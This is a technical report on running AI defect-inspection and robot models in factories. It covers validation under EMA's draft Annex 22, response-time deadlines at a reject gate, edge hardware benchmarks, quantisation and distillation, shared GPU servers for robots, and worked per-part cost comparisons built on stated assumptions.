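These rules may still change. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026 (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reconsidering the exclusion of adaptive and generative models.

Validation also takes time. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) estimates that correcting a model in a regulated plant takes weeks to months, partly because the quality engineers who see the errors cannot retrain the model themselves. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the outdated model keeps making predictions until its replacement is ready. A plant that can't accept this needs its old inspection method or extra staff in the meantime.

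### Choosing between a pretrained and a local model

A small local model is usually the better choice for noticing that a familiar machine is behaving oddly. It needs only normal readings, and may not need many. Wen and Chen's small models used 512 stretches of readings, which a plant saving one a minute would collect in less than nine hours. In practice it would take longer, because the readings have to cover all the speeds, loads and products the machine normally runs with.

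Pretraining helps most when a plant wants the model to name the fault but has only a few labelled examples of each type, as is common where faults are rare. It then makes sense to compare several pretrained models and fine-tune the most promising one. On a new machine with no data, a pretrained forecasting model could, without further training, flag sudden changes from the first day while the plant collects readings for a local model. A firm with hundreds of different machines might accept slightly lower accuracy from one shared model to avoid maintaining and revalidating a separate small model for each machine.

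A firm with six similar grinding machines could test whether a pretrained model works better than a small one on a new machine. It would fine-tune the pretrained model on data from five machines, fit the small model to the same data, and test both on the sixth, repeating this with each machine left out in turn. With only six machines, a lead of one or two percentage points for the pretrained model could easily be chance, and the small model would then be the safer purchase.

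## Response time and running cost

A model that is accurate enough for a plant can still be too slow or too expensive. Suppose a belt carries parts past a camera at 0.5 metres a second, and a gate 0.4 metres further on pushes the bad ones off. A part reaches the gate 0.8 seconds after the camera photographs it. The gate needs 0.1 seconds to swing out, so its command has to arrive within 0.7 seconds. Transferring the picture, running the model and waiting for the PLC must all fit within that time.

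The station must also have enough throughput, measured in parts processed per second, to keep up with the line. If parts move at 0.5 metres per second and are 0.1 metres apart, five arrive every second. A model that takes 0.5 seconds per part would meet the deadline for the first part, but if it handles one at a time, it finishes only two per second and later parts wait longer and longer. Three copies of the model taking turns would keep up, because each would receive a new part every 0.6 seconds.

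A station can also raise its throughput by overlapping the steps, so that it starts on one picture before it has finished the previous one. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) describes a small detector for damage to conveyor belts. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an added AI chip. It processes 30 to 40 pictures a second, or one every 25 to 33 milliseconds, although each picture takes 70 to 90 milliseconds to get from the camera to the screen. Processing several pictures together also raises throughput but adds latency. A station that waited for four pictures would hold the first one for 0.6 seconds, leaving 0.1 seconds for everything else.

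### Late answers

A model can have a low average response time and still give many late answers. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds for 99 parts and 2 seconds for the hundredth. The average is 0.12 seconds, far below the limit, but other parts queue while the model works on the slow one, and 13 in every 100 get their verdict too late. If the software instead stops processing a part once its deadline passes, only one in 100 is late. Engineers therefore ask for the worst case, or at least the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of answers arrive.

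A system is deterministic in its timing if its response time hardly varies. Speed alone doesn't achieve this. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested models that had to answer 1,000 times a second. When four other programs competed for the same processor core, one model missed 19,935 of its 20,000 deadlines. Giving the model real-time priority, so that the other programs had to wait, solved the problem.

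The same tests showed that a processor can slow down when it is lightly loaded. One model took 0.089 milliseconds per answer when it ran 1,000 times a second, but 0.228 milliseconds when it ran 400 times a second. A supplier who tests a model by feeding it pictures without a pause may therefore report a shorter response time than the plant will get.

Ordinary computers add some variation in the delay, called jitter, because the main processor does other work while it receives each picture, starts the graphics processor, waits for it and passes on the result. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) moved this whole loop onto the graphics processor in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*. In a test with a camera and a display, jitter fell from 4.83 to 0.66 milliseconds. The belt moves only 2.4 millimetres in 4.83 milliseconds, so the gate would hardly benefit.

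On a line like the chocolate-bar sorter, where the belt moves at 0.5 metres per second, a delay that varied by 0.1 seconds would put the piston's aim off by 5 centimetres. The plant can avoid this by recording the belt's position when the camera takes the picture and matching it to the model's answer later. The answer must still arrive before the bar reaches the piston, but its exact timing no longer affects the aim.

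Deadlines are hard, firm or soft, depending on what happens when a system misses them. Missing a hard deadline even once is a failure, as when a press stops too late to save someone's hand. With a firm deadline, a late answer is useless, but an occasional miss is tolerable. With a soft deadline, a late answer is still useful but gradually loses value. Replies to operators' questions and warnings of slow wear have soft deadlines.

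Each verdict has a firm deadline at the reject gate. Zhao and Georgantas (2025), in *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency*, warn that late verdicts may let defective items pass unchecked, but this depends on what the gate does when a verdict is missing. If 1% of verdicts are late, 180 parts an hour reach the gate without one. If the gate lets them pass and 0.2% of parts are defective, one defective part gets through about every three hours. If it rejects them, the plant loses almost 180 good parts an hour.

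This calculation assumes that lateness is unrelated to defects. A language model that writes more about doubtful parts would be late on the parts that matter most. Limiting every answer to the same small number of tokens prevents this.

### Why large models are slow

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. For a single request, this gives an upper limit:

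tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes. The computer must read all of them to produce each token, so one that reads 200 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 14 tokens a second. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 3.5 gigabytes and the limit rises to about 57 tokens a second. A 60-token explanation therefore takes at least 4.2 seconds at 16 bits and 1.05 seconds at 4 bits, both too long for the gate. A one-token verdict takes at least 0.07 seconds at 16 bits and 0.02 seconds at 4 bits, plus the time the model needs to process the picture.

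*PlantVLM-Edge* (Wagle, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) measured both times on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA industrial computer with a memory bandwidth of about 205 gigabytes a second. The models answered questions about diseased crops, but the times should be similar for machine parts because they depend mainly on the sizes of the model and the picture. The last two columns are calculated from the measured times.

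| Model | Bits per weight | Weights (GB) | First token (ms) | Each further token (ms) | One-token verdicts per second | Explanation of 60 tokens (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 | 14.1 | 464 | 79.2 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8 | 7.7 | 419 | 44.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 4.5 | 359 | 25.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 16 | 4.3 | 130 | 22.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8 | 2.8 | 123 | 14.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
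| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4 | 2.2 | 123 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 0.74 |

The 7-billion-parameter model can give a one-token verdict in time for the gate, even at 16 bits, but a single computer running it can't keep up with five parts a second. At 4 bits, two computers alternating between parts would have 0.4 seconds for each part and need 0.36, which leaves very little margin. The 2-billion-parameter model keeps up on one computer. At 4 bits it can generate eight tokens in 0.2 seconds, enough for a verdict and the type of defect, but its full explanation still arrives a few hundredths of a second too late for the gate.

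These are averages over 40 requests, so they are a poor guide to rare delays. The smaller model's time to first token had a standard deviation of about 30 milliseconds. Some of this variation may come from differences in image size, which a fixed factory camera would remove.

On a cheaper computer, processing the picture can take up all the allowed time. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) ran another 2-billion-parameter model on the smaller Jetson Orin Nano. The model took 0.74 seconds on average to process the picture and the question, and 5.6 seconds to complete an answer of about 120 tokens.

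Smaller pictures take less time and energy to process, but they contain less detail. When Liao and colleagues reduced the long side from 1,120 to 448 pixels, the energy for a one-token answer fell by a factor of about four. The power draw hardly changed, so the time must have fallen by a similar factor. In a small trial with 25 questions, accuracy dropped from 60% to 48%. A hairline crack could disappear at the lower resolution. If the part always appears in the same place, the plant can crop away the background and keep the part in full detail.

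Models that don't generate text can also be slow. In *Benchmarking Edge Inference Strategies for Deep Learning Models in Industrial Machine Vision*, Gomez Fernandez, Mendez-Rial and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional detector, YOLOv8, with Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description in words. On the Jetson AGX Orin's graphics processor, YOLOv8 took 11 milliseconds per picture and Grounding DINO took 1,083. Grounding DINO received larger pictures, but that explains only part of the nearly hundredfold difference. At that speed, Grounding DINO would miss the gate even without counting the time needed to prepare the picture.

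Comparing computers by calculations per second can mislead buyers. According to *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), one robot model needs at least 108 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, and at least 340 on a Jetson AGX Thor. The Thor can do slightly more calculations per second, but its minimum is higher because its memory bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second, against the card's 1,792. In practice the model took 225 milliseconds on the RTX 5090, about twice the theoretical minimum, so a plant should time its own model on a computer before buying it.

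### Quantisation and distillation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding changes the model slightly. In the crop tests, 8 bits made almost no difference. At 4 bits, the 2-billion-parameter model kept 98.6% of its score for agreement with the reference answers, and the larger model lost less.

This kind of score depends mostly on matching words, so it can stay high even when one changed word turns "defective" into "intact". The plant therefore has to measure the quantised model's escape rate, even if it has already tested the original.

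Quantisation also doesn't guarantee a faster model. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, tested a common 4-bit method on two Jetson computers. It cut memory use by 22% to 48%, but each token took 10% to 56% longer because the software had to convert the weights back before calculating with them. Quantising the model's image-processing part to 8 bits made that part up to 4.7 times slower. Wagle and colleagues used different software and got tokens two to three times faster at 4 bits.

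Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs*, Rao (2026) gave a large model each training picture with its correct label and had it write an explanation. He then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the results, using only 18 to 30 labelled pictures per task. The explanations raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points over fine-tuning on the labels alone. On X-ray pictures of welds, the small model beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, by 10 points.

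The small model handles a narrower range of tasks, so it may need further training for a new product. It is also much slower if it has to write out its reasoning before the verdict. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) measured 0.092 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Orin, so 200 tokens of reasoning would take 18 seconds.

Fine-tuning without a large teacher may be enough. In the crop tests, the fine-tuned models with 2 and 7 billion parameters scored almost the same, and both did badly before fine-tuning. A plant that only needs a verdict may not need even 2 billion parameters. According to *AuroraEdge-V-2B* (2026), which presents a vision-language model built for industrial use, such models lag behind conventional ones in speed and in performance on specific tasks.

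### Verdict first, explanation later

The plant can also let a small model decide at the gate and have a large one describe the rejected parts afterwards. If the station rejects 1% of parts, one arrives for description every 20 seconds. The 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about two seconds per description, so a single computer is enough. When a tool breaks and every part is bad, the model can describe one part in ten. However, the large model's description may not give the small model's reason for rejecting the part.

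One model can produce both verdicts and explanations if it is small. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 256-million-parameter model for steering drones. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it produces a one-token steering command in 51 milliseconds and a one-sentence description in 150 milliseconds. The software schedules the commands first and fits the descriptions in between. An inspection station could schedule verdicts and explanations the same way, though the explanations might still not reflect how the model reached its verdicts.

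### Several movements per model call

A robot arm needs new commands many times a second, more often than most robot models can process a picture. The models therefore plan several movements at once. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts π0, a well-known robot model, at 19 calls a second on a Jetson Thor, with 50 movements planned per call. If the robot makes 50 movements a second, each call covers one second.

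In exchange, the robot reacts late. If a part slips just after the camera takes its picture, the robot may continue its planned movements for a second before responding. It can instead carry out only the first ten movements before taking another picture, but this requires five times as many model calls. In either case, a faster control loop on the robot has to turn the planned movements into motor commands.

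### Shared servers for a fleet of robots

Planning ahead also leaves the robot's AI computer idle while the arm moves. In *ROSA*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) propose that robots in a factory share a pool of powerful graphics processors over the network. Before work starts, ROSA's scheduler sets which processor runs which model, how many requests to process together and how often each robot can request new movements. The researchers, all affiliated with NVIDIA, tested the system with eight server processors and up to 64 simulated robots that replayed recorded pictures, and also ran it on one real arm.

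In the most demanding task, assembling a kit, each robot depended on four models. One planned its movements and had to answer within 0.2 seconds, another planned the overall steps, a third checked twice a second for danger, and a fourth checked whether the task was succeeding. Jiang and colleagues counted an action, meaning one round of planned movements, only if the models met their time requirements for it.

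| Arrangement of eight processors | Robots | Actions per second that met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One processor per model for each robot | 2 | 7.4 |
| Shared, divided equally between the models | 8 | 29.5 |
| ROSA | 8 | 23.9 |
| Shared, divided equally between the models | 32 | 0 |
| ROSA | 32 | 89.4 |
| ROSA | 64 | 78.8 |

ROSA's robots together performed about 12 times as many actions per second as the robots with their own processors. This was because ROSA served 32 robots instead of two; each robot was slower, at 2.8 actions a second instead of 3.7. Simple sharing did better than ROSA with eight robots, but with 32 the robots sent so many requests that the typical answer took 0.53 seconds and none met the 0.2-second deadline. ROSA avoided this by limiting the request rate and giving more processors to the model that planned the movements. Across all the single-task tests, ROSA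 outperformed simple sharing by a factor of at most 2.44.

The eight processors seem to have reached their limit somewhere between 32 and 64 robots. At 64 robots, the total fell, and only 97.2% of the movement requests met their deadline, below the 99% target. At 32 robots, 99.96% met it, which still means about two late answers a minute across the fleet. A robot that gets no answer in time stops and resends the request, and after three missed deadlines in a row it calls a person.

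Whether sharing saves money is less clear. The comparison gave each robot four expensive server processors, whereas a plant would more likely install one small computer per robot. Suppose a server processor costs $30,000 and a small onboard computer $4,000. The shared arrangement for 32 robots would then cost $7,500 per robot. The onboard computer would be cheaper if it could run all four models in time, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. A shared server can also stop many robots at once when it fails, so the plant has to pay for spare processors.

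### Cost per part

The cost of inspecting one part is

(H + I + V)/N + c + d × e × E + (1 − d) × f × F

H is the cost of the hardware, I is the cost of integrating it into the line, and V is the cost of setting up and validating the model. N is the number of parts the station inspects during its life, and c is the running cost per part, including computing. The share of defective parts is d, the escape rate is e, and the false-reject rate is f. E is the cost of one escape, and F is the cost of one false reject.

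The two production lines below are invented examples. All their prices and error rates are assumptions, which a plant should replace with its own quotes and test results. The first line is the belt with the reject gate, which makes 72 million cheap parts a year. The second is a workshop that makes 20,000 parts a year in batches of 500, with a different product in each batch.

| Assumption, for three years of use | High-volume line | Small-batch workshop |
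|---|---|---|
| Parts | 216 million | 60,000 |
| Share defective | 0.2% | 1% |
| Camera, lighting and integration | $55,000 | $25,000 |
| Computer for a small model | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Computer for a vision-language model | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Upkeep and electricity | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Setup and validation, small model | $20,000 | $1,500 per product |
| Setup and validation, vision-language model | $20,000 | $300 per product |
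| Cost of an escape | $10 | $200 |
| Cost of a false reject | $0.05, for the lost part | $1, for a second look |

The small model misses 2% of defective parts and rejects 1% of good ones. The vision-language model misses 5% and rejects 2%, in line with the finding that conventional detectors are usually better at this decision. In the workshop, a person could do the job instead, taking 30 seconds per part at $36 an hour and making as many errors as the vision-language model. The costs per 1,000 parts are then:

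| Cost per 1,000 parts | High volume, small model | High volume, vision-language model | Workshop, small model | Workshop, vision-language model | Workshop, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, integration and upkeep | $0.40 | $0.42 | $683 | $750 | $0 |
| Setup and validation | $0.09 | $0.09 | $3,000 | $600 | $0 |
| Inspector's time | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| Escapes | $0.40 | $1.00 | $40 | $100 | $100 |
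| False rejects | $0.50 | $1.00 | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $1.39 | $2.51 | $3,733 | $1,470 | $420 |

On the high-volume line, the vision-language model costs about $80,000 a year more than the small one, and nearly all of the difference comes from missed defects and false rejects. Raising the price of its computer from $5,000 to $25,000 would add only 9 cents per 1,000 parts.

In the workshop, setup costs more than errors. The vision-language model is far cheaper than a small model that needs new pictures and training for every product. Avoiding that work is an expected benefit of foundation models. But a human inspector is cheaper still, because inspecting 20,000 parts takes only 167 hours a year. A computer that cost $20,000 more would add $333 per 1,000 parts.

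The vision-language model is cheapest at intermediate batch sizes. With batches of 5,000 instead of 500, it would cost $255 per 1,000 parts, while the small model and the person would each cost about $420.

The setup cost is low, but a workshop making small batches can't collect the 300 defective parts it would need to show an escape rate below 1% for a given product. A batch of 500 parts with 1% defective contains only about five. The workshop would have to rely on results from similar products, which is reasonable for a bracket but hardly for a brake part.

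### Cloud or on-site computing

A cloud provider charges for each use, while a computer in the plant costs about the same however much it is used. If a picture, the instruction and a one-token verdict total 1,000 tokens, and the provider charges 50 cents per million tokens, each verdict costs a twentieth of a cent. The workshop would pay $10 a year, too little to justify buying a $5,000 computer for this job alone. The high-volume line would pay $36,000 a year, so it would recover the price of the computer in about seven weeks.

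Electricity hardly changes the comparison. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Liao and colleagues measured 78 joules for a complete answer of about 120 tokens. A million such answers would use about 22 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $4 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The larger costs of on-site computing are maintenance staff and a spare computer to take over when the main one breaks.

Timing favours on-site computing at the gate, where 50 parts would arrive without a verdict if the internet connection failed for ten seconds. It matters much less in the workshop, where a worker can wait a few seconds for an answer. A workshop with secret designs may still prefer its own computer, even though it costs more.

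The high-volume line could also use the small model to decide on site and a cloud model to explain the rejects. At the assumed error rates, the line would send about 860,000 pictures a year to the cloud model. If each explanation cost a tenth of a cent, the total would be $860 a year. A broken connection would delay only the explanations.
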